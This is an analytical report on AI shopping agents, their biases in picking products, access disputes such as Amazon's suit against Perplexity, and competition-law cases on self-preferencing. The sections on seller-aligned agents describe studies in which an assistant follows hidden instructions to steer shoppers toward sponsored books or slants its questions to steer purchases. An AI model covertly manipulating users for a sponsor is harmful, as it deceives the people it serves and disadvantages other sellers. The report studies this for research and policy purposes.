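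The agents may agree partly because they choose from short lists of candidates. Muse, Meta's agent, is the only one of the four that fully shows its research. It almost always begins with Meta's own product catalogue, from which it takes at most 50 options. It sometimes also searches the web with a browser, and then opens three product pages on average. Muse may therefore never compare the price and reviews of a seller missing from Meta's catalogue with those of other sellers. Moore and Moore infer from the overlap that the other agents search just as narrowly. That's possible, but agents that searched widely would also agree if they all looked for good reviews at a low price.

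### Brands, trust and unverifiable claims

ACES can't isolate the effect of a brand, because its "product" term combines the brand with every other fixed feature of a listing. The nearest evidence from the Andreessen Horowitz study concerns sellers. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026), the agents recommended a more trusted seller over a cheaper one in 72% of 275 comparisons. Discounts below 10% made no difference, and the agents avoided the cheaper seller once its discount exceeded 50%. When two sellers charged the same price, the agents recommended the one with the better return policy 86% of the time.

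This is sensible behaviour, since a very low price from an unknown shop may mean a counterfeit. The agents in ACES, which noticed tiny discounts, had an easier problem because every listing came from the same shop. A small discount doesn't win the agent's recommendation and a very large one looks suspicious, so a new seller has to build a reputation some other way.

Claims in product descriptions raise a similar difficulty. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asks a model to choose between two products whose descriptions contain claims of authority or popularity at three strengths. For skincare, the mildest authority claim is that dermatologists gave some input, and the strongest cites a university laboratory, a journal article and a 97% recommendation rate. If such a claim is true, it's a good reason to buy. This kind of experiment can measure how much the claim affects the model's choice, but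 whether the model is wrong to believe it depends on how often real sellers lie. A seller can write the strongest version as easily as the mildest, and an agent that sees only the two descriptions can't check whether the claim is true.

A product's source may also affect whether an agent chooses it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents favour items from some sources over others, and uses matched comparisons with controls for position to separate this preference from the effect of result order. An agent with good reasons to trust one shop or website more than another would also show some source preference.

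### Agents that work for the seller

In the experiments described so far, the agent worked for the shopper, even when a shop or seller influenced it. Colville worried that the provider of a personal agent might take money to steer purchases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested how such steering affects shoppers. Participants chose an eBook from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or an AI shopping assistant. The researchers randomly chose which books were sponsored, and in some conditions gave the assistant hidden instructions to persuade people to choose them.

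The study consisted of two preregistered experiments with 2,012 participants in total. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that participants chose sponsored books substantially more often when they were actively persuaded in conversation than when the books were placed in search results.

It is less certain whether the participants ended up worse off. The researchers also had them choose between keeping the book and receiving a dollar. If persuasion had pushed people towards books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar, but the difference between conditions wasn't significant. This choice may not be sensitive enough to detect mild disappointment. Many books in the catalogue may also have pleased the same person equally well, in which case the harm fell mainly on writers whose books weren't sponsored.

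These participants made the final choice themselves. Someone who lets an agent buy without asking gives up that check, and the agent can pick the sponsored product without having to persuade anybody. The ACES results don't rule this out, because an agent that discounts a "Sponsored" tag on a web page could still follow its own provider's instruction to favour a sponsor.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines a subtler method, in which the agent's choice of questions affects what it recommends. An agent that asks about battery life but never about weight could lead a shopper towards a heavy laptop without saying anything false. The paper tests this with synthetic users, so it shows how the method could work but not how real shoppers would respond.

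### Vague requests and specific needs

The main objection to ACES is that few people shop this way. Someone buying a watch usually wants one for swimming, to match a phone, or under a certain price. Moore and Moore also report that agents start by checking what they have stored about the user, so even a short request may come with a lot of detail that ACES leaves out.

A user's specific needs change what agents pick. When Moore and Moore asked agents to choose between two hair stylers, the agents chose the cheaper Shark FlexStyle over the Dyson Airwrap in 91% of cases. They chose the Dyson in 51% of runs when the user had fine or colour-treated hair, and in 88% when the user needed a styler for everyday use. The change was even larger for software. Agents asked for general graphic design software chose Canva in 78% of runs and Adobe in none, but they chose Adobe every time if the user needed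 professional-level output.

A seller that loses on the vague request can therefore still win customers whose needs suit its product. That is encouraging for competition, provided that users state those needs and the agent considers the product. But these tests didn't shuffle the order of the results, so they can't show whether stating specific needs also makes the agent less sensitive to a product's position.

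ACES gives some evidence that a product's position on the page has almost no effect when only one product meets the request. When the researchers asked for a particular brand, or set a budget that only one product met, the newest models made no mistakes wherever the product was placed. When they asked for a particular colour, only Claude Sonnet 4 made errors, in 3.8% of runs.

The effect remains when a shopper's need rules out some products but leaves several to choose from. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick tag, but they still favoured some positions.

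The logit formula helps to explain the difference. With Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row multiplies any product's odds of being picked by 3.4. This raises a 50% chance to 77%. A product that already had a 98% chance because it suits the user far better than its rivals rises only to 99.4%, and a poor match with a 2% chance rises only to 6.5%. So position matters less the more clearly the user's needs favour one product. But if someone asks for a waterproof watch under $100 and four watches qualify, position can still decide which seller gets the sale.

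That may matter little to the shopper if the four watches are equally good. It matters more to the sellers, especially if millions of people use the same agent and it favours the same position in the results each time. To measure how much of the effect remains in real purchases, researchers would need to give agents requests with different levels of detail, shuffle the results for each request, and let the agents reason as much as they do in the products people use.

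## Shopping agents in use: access disputes, default settings and regulators' tests

A shopping agent can only compare sellers that give it access to their shops or send it their catalogues. Since 2025, Amazon has tried to block several companies' agents from its shop, while Google, OpenAI and others have built systems that connect agents to other sellers. These arrangements narrow the agent's options before it ranks anything.

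Access disputes are easier to observe than steering, which means directing a shopper towards an option because it benefits the agent's developer, a shop or an advertiser. Court rulings and company announcements show who has access to what, but outsiders have a much harder time telling whether the agents people use already steer them. Most of what regulators have written about steering is prediction.

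### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the shop, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the dispute by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

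According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon also said Comet made shopping on its site worse and put customers' privacy at risk. It added, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, that it has to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers.

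Perplexity replied that Amazon really wanted to protect its advertising revenue. Both sides could be right. Advertisers on Amazon pay to reach human shoppers, and in the ACES experiments a "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to pick a product.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The court thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

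On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. Their reasoning depends on how Comet works (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The browser on the shopper's computer loads the Amazon page. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The federal anti-hacking law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the shopper was accessing Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

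The judges ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the facts before them. They set no broader rule on AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. The claim in Rijo's article that no statute lets retailers bar agents therefore goes further than the ruling. Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands, and the case returns to the district court with no injunction against the Assistant. Because the dispute is about access, it provides no evidence on whether the Assistant steers shoppers.

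### Muse and Amazon's own agents

In September 2026, Amazon also blocked Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched that month. Unlike Comet, Muse runs on its own computer and browser in the cloud and pays with a card generated for each purchase, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only*. It asks the user before spending money.

These details could matter in court because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning relied on the Amazon page loading on the shopper's own machine, whereas with Muse a remote computer opens the page. A judge might still decide that the shopper is the one accessing Amazon, but the Perplexity ruling doesn't settle that question.

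Amazon had already begun restricting AI companies in August 2025, when it added six crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, to its robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors may access. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) quotes the analyst who noticed the change. He thought Amazon wanted to stop companies from training models on its data, but that it was too late to do so. A shopping agent visits on behalf of one customer, so a company could reasonably object to crawlers and still admit agents. Amazon says publicly that agents may improve shopping but must identify themselves so that it can monitor them and protect customers' data.

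In May 2026, Amazon replaced its shopping assistant, Rufus, with Alexa for Shopping. Users had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant answers queries in the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

Amazon also now lists products it doesn't carry, through a feature called Shop Direct. One of its AI shopping agents, Buy for Me, places orders on other shops' websites, according to *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* by Forrester, a market research firm. In March 2026 Amazon began accepting product feeds from merchants who want to appear in Shop Direct. Forrester thinks Amazon is trying to win back people who now start on Google. In Forrester's February survey, 71% of US online adults had used Google to search for products in the past month, and 54% had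 used Amazon.

Amazon restricts other companies' agents in its own shop while its own agent buys from other shops. This difference in treatment and the default position of Alexa for Shopping are both observable, but neither shows that Alexa favours Amazon's own brands over comparable products. Showing that would take a controlled test.

In a similar dispute, Meta introduced terms in October 2025 that excluded rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025, and in June 2026 the European Commission imposed its own temporary measures to restore access. This dispute, too, was about which agents people could reach, not what the agents recommended.

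### How sellers get into an agent's catalogue

A shop that wants agents to buy from it has to make its catalogue readable by software and let the agent fill a basket, choose delivery and pay. Two sets of shared technical rules, or protocols, cover most of these steps. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on AI agents by France's competition authority, describes how they differ:

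- Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with companies including Shopify, Walmart, Visa and Stripe, and launched it in January 2026. A shop publishes a file on its website that lists the services and payment methods it supports, and agents can read the file.
- OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. A shop applies to join, sends OpenAI regular updates of its catalogue and builds the connections needed to take an order.

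OpenAI's and Google's protocols are both open source, so a small shop can adopt them without negotiating with every agent developer. OpenAI keeps more control over which shops take part, because it decides which applicants to admit. Google's protocol lets shops use the file without applying, though Google can still decide which shops its own agent shows.

A shopper may have agreed to a purchase days before the agent makes it, so the shop also has to confirm at payment that the agent's permission is still valid. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots, which could address part of Amazon's complaint about agents that don't identify themselves. Mastercard and American Express have launched their own systems.

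Many sellers join AI shopping services by default. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, automatically gives ChatGPT access to the products of eligible merchants in its catalogue. Google has also automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in its checkout. This probably helps small shops that would never have set up a connection themselves. It may also put similar shops that use other software at a disadvantage, although nobody has measured by how much.

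The rest have trouble making their pages readable to agents. The French opinion cites an estimate that agents can reliably recommend products from less than 1% of web pages in France. The figure comes from Mirakl, which announced it along with a product to fix the problem, so it may be too low.

### How agent developers earn money

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell subscriptions to their assistants, but developers have made different decisions about advertising. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and on Go, a paid plan. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans had no ads. Anthropic said in February that it wanted to keep Claude free of ads, and Perplexity stopped its own tests because it feared losing users' trust. As of July, Google had no ads in Gemini.

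OpenAI first charged advertisers $60 to show an ad a thousand times. By April the price had fallen to $25, or $3 to $5 per click. The Autorité de la concurrence suggests that advertisers pay this much because an agent can build a detailed profile of each user.

OpenAI says advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers because a separate system displays them. A second developer told the French authority that its advertisements couldn't technically influence answers. The authority says it received no equivalent assurance about commercial partnerships. Partnerships could therefore be a way for money to influence recommendations without appearing as advertising, although the lack of an assurance isn't evidence that partners get better treatment.

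Even a separate advertisement can be hard to recognise. OpenAI and its competitors could adopt a format, still in testing, in which clicking an advertisement starts a conversation with the advertiser. Some companies that responded to the French authority worry that users will mistake the advertiser's suggestions for the agent's own. European law requires platforms to label advertising clearly, but users may forget a label shown at the start of a long conversation.

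Developers can also charge sellers a commission on each order. Colville expects the developer of a dominant agent to charge high commissions, but their form also affects the developer's incentives. If every seller pays the same percentage, the developer earns more when the agent recommends expensive products. If only some sellers pay, it earns more when the agent recommends those sellers. A fixed fee per order that every seller pays would create neither incentive. These are all predictions based on incentives, and a developer that wants to keep its users may not act on those incentives.

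Outside researchers could test for some of these effects without access to the company's systems. They could make the same shopping requests from free and paid accounts, or before and after a retailer signs a partnership, and compare the results with those of an agent that has no such deal.

### The French authority's opinion

The French opinion of 17 July 2026 is the most detailed official study of these agents so far. The authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative, interviewed companies and received about forty responses to a public consultation. The opinion mostly quotes respondents without naming them, so their interests are hard to judge. It is advisory and does not find that any company broke the law.

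The authority states that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. It took the figure from the news site 01net, which cited the research firm Sensor Tower. The opinion counts ordinary chatbots as AI agents, so the 84% is not a share of purchases made by agents.

When the authority published its opinion, agents in France could recommend products but not complete purchases, so users had to go to the shop to pay. Agents accounted for less than 5% of visits to French shopping sites. Some respondents expect that share to reach almost 25% by 2030, which would make agents an important route to customers, but this is a guess about a service that hadn't yet launched.

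### ChatGPT and Gemini on shopping questions

Between 20 and 30 May 2026, the authority tested which websites ChatGPT and Gemini consult when people ask for shopping advice. It asked both agents 350 opening questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. It followed each of the 200 questions about electronics and appliances with a request for specific offers, with prices, from French retailers. Reports of the test give its size as either 350 or 550 questions, depending on whether they count the follow-ups.

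An AI model generated the questions from a prompt asking for realistic requests, and staff then checked them. The authority used the agents' APIs with web search switched on and recorded the websites each agent consulted.

The two agents relied on very different sources. For the opening questions, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 87% of the time, while Gemini's most common source was YouTube, at 19%. The table shows how often they consulted some of the main sites for the follow-up questions.

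| Website | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit (discussion site) | 85.5% | at most 14.5% |
| Darty (retailer) | 34% | 42% |
| Fnac (retailer) | 26.5% | 49.5% |
| Boulanger (retailer) | 23.5% | 43.5% |
| Idealo (price comparison) | 16% | 87% |
| Cdiscount (retailer) | at most 12% | 62.5% |

Some of these percentages differ from the published ones. The opinion gives Reddit's share of ChatGPT's follow-up questions as 49%, but that figure seems to have been calculated using the 350 opening questions instead of the 200 follow-ups. The table uses 200 throughout. "At most" marks sites outside an agent's ten most consulted, whose share can't exceed that of the tenth site.

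Part of the difference comes from how the agents search. ChatGPT often translated a French question into English before searching, which led it to more British and American sites. It almost always ran four searches per question, while Gemini averaged 2.8 for opening questions and more than six for follow-ups. As a result, a French retailer or price comparison site may have a much better chance of influencing the answer if the shopper uses Gemini.

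The sources ChatGPT showed users gave little idea of what it had read. It consulted Reddit for 306 of the opening questions but cited the site in only two answers.

Gemini used YouTube, which Google also owns, about twice as often as ChatGPT did for the opening questions. This could be self-preferencing, but YouTube has a lot of product reviews, and the test included no neutral agents as a baseline. Gemini also used YouTube very little for the follow-up questions, when the user was closer to buying.

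Amazon is not among the ten sites that either agent consulted most, though several other large retailers are. A likely reason is that Amazon blocks OpenAI's and Google's bots, but the authority didn't test this. If the blocks are the cause, a shop's own decision changed what the agents read, without any steering by the agents' developers.

The authority says the test's results have no statistical significance and shouldn't count as findings. It also warns that the agents may behave differently in their consumer apps, and that Gemini's website seems to include more of Google's own services. The test may therefore have missed the setting where Google is most likely to favor its own services.

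The test is also limited because the authority counted the sites the agents consulted, not the products or sellers they recommended. Two agents could read different reviews and still recommend the same washing machine. The results are good evidence that the agents research differently, but they can't show that either one steers shoppers. The authority published its data and code and invited others to improve on the test.

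### What retailers report and what they fear

Some retailers told the authority that they already couldn't work out why agents showed some sellers and not others, and that they suspected agents visited only a few sites before answering. These complaints come from companies that want more visibility, but the second fits Moore and Moore's finding that Muse searches narrowly.

Short answers also leave less room for competitors. A search engine typically shows ten links on its first page, while an agent often shows only a few offers. The agent's developer sets the number, which is at least three unless the user asks for more. One developer argued that this can help small shops, because the agent looks for the product that best suits the request rather than the biggest seller. That could well be true, but the opinion contains no test of it.

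The authority treats self-preferencing as a future risk. Agent developers could favour their own services, refuse to carry a competitor's app or give partners better terms. Courts have dealt with similar conduct by search engines and online shops, but the opinion doesn't document a case of an agent doing this with products.

Repeat orders could make such favouritism last. An agent that reorders coffee every month may treat its first pick as the default and keep buying that brand without checking whether a rival has become cheaper or better. If a commercial deal influenced the first choice, it also influences every later order, and the shopper may never look at the alternatives again. A developer could easily reduce the problem by having the agent compare prices before each order.

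Switching agents may not be easy either. An agent that has learned someone's preferences and can access their calendar and email is more useful than a new one, so people may keep it even if they dislike some of its recommendations.

### The authority's recommendations

The opinion makes six recommendations:

1. Governments should first enforce the laws they already have. If agents need specific rules, authorities should start with guidelines or talks with companies, and any new legislation should come from the European Union.
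2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agents and their partnerships with them, whether users can really replace a built-in agent with another, and the criteria agents use to select and rank services.
3. Agent developers should have fair access to the channels through which they reach customers. The Commission should consider bringing the online marketplaces that distribute AI models under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on gatekeepers.
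4. Public bodies should teach people how agents work, enforce consumer law, run technical experiments and coordinate with one another.
5. Companies with large digital services should let other developers' agents connect to them, and users should be able to take their data to another agent.
6. The technical standards for shopping by agents should stay open, so that no dominant company controls them.

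Of the six recommendations, the second most directly addresses agents' skewed picks, but it is only a call for vigilance. One retailer had wanted agent developers to explain their rankings and perhaps let sellers contest them. None of the recommendations would specifically require that, or require developers to publish how often their agents pick the developers' own or partners' products.

### The argument for waiting

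The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research organisation, argues in its submission to the French inquiry that integration lowers costs and that intervention would be premature. The submission also distinguishes assistants, which respond when a user starts a task, from early agents that take actions themselves. Rules designed for today's assistants might work badly for the next generation of agents.

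The French authority accepts part of this argument. It acknowledges that people save time when an agent is built into software they already use, because they don't have to switch between programs. A large majority of those it consulted preferred to keep the existing legal framework, and its first recommendation mostly does so. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how closely authorities should watch these companies in the meantime.

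The case for waiting is strongest when a risk depends on abilities agents don't yet have. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in March 2026 that agents may not always serve the people who use them. It also said that agents told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate prices without any company intending it. France's Autorité de la concurrence thinks current agents have too little freedom to negotiate for such coordination to happen.

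The case for waiting is weaker for access and defaults, which already affect competitors. Microsoft has built Copilot into its office software, and Google has built Gemini into Android. If users settle on these agents because they are already there, acting later may be harder. But the WhatsApp case suggests that regulators can act quickly under existing law. Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend its new terms about ten weeks after they appeared, before they had fully taken effect.

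That case was unusually easy to detect because Meta had written the exclusion into its published terms. A preference inside an agent's recommendations would leave no such document, so an authority that waits for proof needs a way to collect it. The French authority could start by repeating its May test in the consumer apps, asking each question several times and recording which product and seller the agent recommends.

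## Self-preferencing cases against search engines and online shops

Competition authorities have dealt with favouritism in recommendations before, though not in those made by AI agents. The fullest example is the European Union's case against Google over its comparison shopping service. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened proceedings in November 2010, and the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024. The case shows what an authority would have to prove about an agent and how long that might take.

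### How Google displayed its own shopping service

A comparison shopping service collects offers from online shops for people to compare, but sells nothing itself. Google brought its version, Froogle, to Europe in 2004, when several rivals were already established there. *Antitrust* (2017), the European Commission's announcement of its decision against Google, quotes the sentence "Froogle simply doesn't work" from an internal Google document written in 2006.

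In 2008, Google began showing results from its own service in eye-catching boxes at or near the top of the search page. Rival services could appear only as ordinary blue links. Google's ranking algorithms, including one called Panda, tended to push those links down the results, but Google exempted its own boxes. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

Few people look past the first page of search results. The ten ordinary results on that page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, while the top result on the second page received about 1%. Some of that gap exists because search engines try to put the most relevant results first. But moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, so position itself affected what people clicked, as it affected what the shopping agents chose in the ACES experiments.

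Visits to Google's service rose 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France after the practice began in each country. A service with few visitors can easily multiply them, so the losses at rival sites are better evidence. The European Commission found that traffic to certain rivals suddenly dropped by 85% in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France, and concluded that other factors couldn't explain the drops.

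In June 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for its conduct in 13 countries and gave it 90 days to stop.

### Why favouritism alone was not enough

EU law allows a company to dominate a market but not to abuse that position. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2024) states that a dominant company doesn't automatically break the law by treating its own products better than its competitors'. The Commission also had to show that Google's conduct could restrict competition and departed from "competition on the merits", which means winning customers through things like price, quality and innovation.

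Three facts about the market helped to establish this:

- Comparison services needed visitors from Google. More visitors attracted more shops, which made a service more useful and attracted more visitors, so losing traffic could start a decline that ended in closure.
- People concentrated on the first three to five results and tended to assume that the most visible ones were the most relevant.
- Visits from Google made up a large share of rivals' traffic, and rivals couldn't effectively replace them with advertising, mobile apps or visitors who came directly.

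The Commission had to show that Google's conduct could force rivals to close, using specific evidence such as the traffic figures, but not that any rival had closed. Google responded with two studies that it said showed traffic to rivals hardly changed when it removed the boxes. The Court of Justice held that these studies were insufficient because they removed only the promotion of Google's own service. The harm came from combining that promotion with the demotion of rivals, so a proper comparison had to remove both.

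Google also argued that the Commission should have checked whether the conduct could exclude equally efficient rivals. The court accepted that this test can be relevant but said it isn't required, and that the market conditions in this case would have made its results unreliable.

The Commission had also claimed that the boxes strengthened Google's position in general web search. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected this claim in 2021 because the evidence of possible harm was too imprecise, but it left the fine unchanged.

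Google argued in its efficiency defence that the boxes improved its search engine and that it couldn't show rivals' results with the same reliability and quality. A company that raises such a defence has to prove it, and Google did not persuade the Commission or the General Court. The Court of Justice refused to reopen the question of reliability because it hears appeals only on points of law. These decisions did not make product improvements illegal. The Commission accepted that Google could promote results it considered relevant, but objected that Google did not apply the same standards to its rivals' results.

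### What happened after the decision

The 2017 order required Google to position and display rival services using the same processes and methods as for its own, and left Google to decide how. It is uncertain how well this worked. In *ECJ confirms Google has destroyed competition and misled consumers*, a statement on the 2024 judgment, the German comparison service idealo complains that Google still favours its own services and that no functioning compliance mechanism exists. idealo has been suing Google for damages since 2019, so it has an interest in saying this. The judgment doesn't settle how well the order worked, because it concerns whether the 2017 decision was lawful.

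Even a well-designed remedy might have come too late for many rivals. By the time of the decision, Google had been favouring its own service for over nine years in Germany and the United Kingdom. Some rivals had recovered part of their lost traffic, but none had recovered all of it.

### The Digital Markets Act

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission designates certain large companies as gatekeepers for particular services. These companies must then follow a list of rules, whether or not anyone has proved that they harmed a rival. One rule, quoted in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024), forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own products and services "more favourably" than similar ones from other companies. Fines can reach 10% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

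In September 2023, the Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. As of late 2026, it's unclear whether the ranking rule covers any AI agent. The Act's list of services includes virtual assistants, and its definition of ranking applies even when a company presents only one result, so an agent's pick could in principle count. But the duties apply only to a gatekeeper's designated services. Google's or Amazon's agent might fall under the rule if it forms part of a designated search engine or marketplace, as Alexa for Shopping arguably does now that it answers queries in Amazon's main search bar. A separate coding agent would be harder to include without a new designation.

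### The cases against Amazon

Amazon runs a marketplace and sells its own goods there. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon chooses one seller's offer as the featured offer, also called the Buy Box, which shoppers get by default. In December 2022, Amazon settled an EU investigation by promising to treat all sellers equally when it chooses the featured offer, and to show a second offer if its price or delivery is sufficiently different. The European Commission made these promises binding without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

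The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege, among other things, that Amazon biased its search results towards its own products over "ones that Amazon knows are of better quality". If the FTC has internal documents that support this, they could be stronger evidence than any statistical study of rankings, because they would show what Amazon knew.

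Judge John Chun let the case proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). techyes' *Ftc amazon antitrust motion to dismiss* (2024) reports that he left for trial the question of whether Amazon's policies had business benefits that justified them. Amazon argues that its practices are good for shoppers and for the small businesses that sell in its shop, and this efficiency defence remains open in the United States.

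The trial was due in October 2026, but Chun moved it to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC have since argued over whether to keep that date. Chun will decide without a jury whether Amazon broke the law and, if it did, will consider remedies later.

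The trial may reveal little about Amazon's own brands. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the filings of October and November 2026 centred on Amazon's pricing rules. The FTC says that Amazon denies sellers the Buy Box if it finds a lower price on another website, and that its pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust. Penalising sellers for offering lower prices elsewhere is different from favouring Amazon Basics in search results.

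### Whether Amazon ranks its own brands higher

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited frequent Amazon customers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and results for about six weeks. The data cover 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 results, of which 1.3% were for Amazon's own brands.

In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, those products had an average position of 33, compared with 43 for the rest. But they were also cheaper, at about $26 compared with $38, and had more than twice as many customer ratings. A good ranking system might place them higher for those reasons alone. To separate the two explanations, the researchers fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

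position = a·(Amazon brand) + b·(sponsored) + c·(other features) + search

The last term limits the comparison to products in the same search. The other features include price, ratings, delivery speed and how closely the title matches the search. Lower position numbers are closer to the top, so a negative *a* means Amazon's brands rank better than the other features predict.

*a* was −6.2 without the other features and −3.8 with them. The second figure means that an Amazon brand ranked nearly four places higher than a similar product from another company. Sponsored products ranked about 6.6 places higher in the same analysis. Other well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, gained less than one place, which was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the explanation that Amazon's brands ranked higher simply because shoppers like familiar brands.

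Farronato and colleagues couldn't observe how often people clicked on or bought each product. If shoppers choose Amazon Basics batteries unusually often, Amazon could justify ranking them higher without favouritism. The researchers also warn that ranking Amazon's brands higher doesn't necessarily hurt consumers.

Waldfogel used more data but controlled for fewer factors. He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from mid-2023 to March 2024 and collected 8.2 million usable listings. After adjusting for price, ratings, sponsorship and eligibility for Prime delivery, he found that Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher than expected. This is far more than the four places found in the other study, but the two studies used different searches and countries, and Waldfogel's lists were about twice as long. He also compared Amazon with 142 other common brands and found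 that few had a similar advantage.

His most useful result is that Amazon's advantage fell abruptly from about 30 places to 20 about two months after the EU designated it as a gatekeeper, while other brands' positions did not change. Shoppers' opinion of Amazon's brands is unlikely to have changed so suddenly, so Amazon probably changed how it treated those brands. Most of the fall came from a change in which Amazon products appeared in the results, since the same product in the same search dropped by only about two places.

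It's less clear that the Digital Markets Act caused the change. The advantage also fell outside the EU, and the FTC sued Amazon in the same month as the designation. Amazon said in its March 2024 compliance report that its ranking models don't distinguish between its products and other sellers'.

In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) found almost no favouritism in more than a million daily observations from Amazon's sites in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They measured how visible a product was in unsponsored results across the whole site, rather than its place in one search.

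In one test, the researchers tracked products that both Amazon and other companies sell, to see whether a product became more visible when Amazon was its featured seller. The product is identical in both cases, so its quality can't explain a difference in visibility. After adjusting for price, delivery and other features, they found a significant advantage for Amazon in only one of eight samples, and it was small (4.9%, among best-selling products in France). In their other test, Amazon Basics products were 46–50% less visible than similar products that other sellers offer under their own brands.

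These results may be compatible with those of Farronato and colleagues, because a brand could rank well in the searches where it appears but appear in few searches. The results also depend on the choice of controls. In their test of identical products, Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for how well products sell, which helps to account for popularity. But a high position also increases sales, so this adjustment could hide some of the favouritism it is meant to isolate.

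Another approach is to compare how products perform once they are ranked. If a shop places its own products too high, they should sell worse than other products in the same position. Researchers have applied this test to Spotify playlists and Amazon's e-books, but it requires data on sales or other outcomes, which companies rarely share.

### Applying the same tests to an agent's pick

Market power would be the hardest element to establish against most coding agents. Google had more than 90% of the search market in most of the countries the Commission examined, and few people used more than one search engine. Claude Code's 39% in JetBrains' survey is well below 90%, though it isn't a market share, and developers can use several agents. The 84% reported by the French authority is the combined figure for three competing companies.

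An agent's maker could also be dominant in another market. If Google used its search engine to push people towards Gemini, or Microsoft used its office software to push Copilot, the case would look more like Google Shopping, where Google used its power in search to gain customers for a weaker service. Anthropic has no comparable position, so even a real bias towards its own tools might not be an abuse of dominance.

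Unequal treatment is easier to measure in an agent but may be harder to trace to a decision. The Commission could point to specific algorithms that applied to rivals and not to Google. An agent may have no written ranking rule, because its preferences can come from training, possibly without anyone at the company having chosen them. Something like a rule is most likely to be in the harness, which contains instructions and skill files that an authority could demand to see.

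However, an authority can run controlled tests on an agent, whereas the Amazon researchers had to adjust for differences between products and could not be sure they had accounted for every important one. Tests that use models unconnected to the agent's maker as a baseline could show that the agent treats its maker's products differently, even if no document explains why. The tests would need to use the version of the agent that customers use, including its harness.

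The evidence on effects is weakest. A supplier would need to show that it depends on agents for customers it can't find elsewhere. Agents still brought French shops few of their visits in mid-2026, so most shops could probably survive without them. Coding agents may already matter more to sellers of databases and hosting, but nobody has published figures on how many new customers these companies gain or lose because of an agent's choice. The General Court's rejection of the claim about general search suggests that a plausible account of future harm would not be enough.

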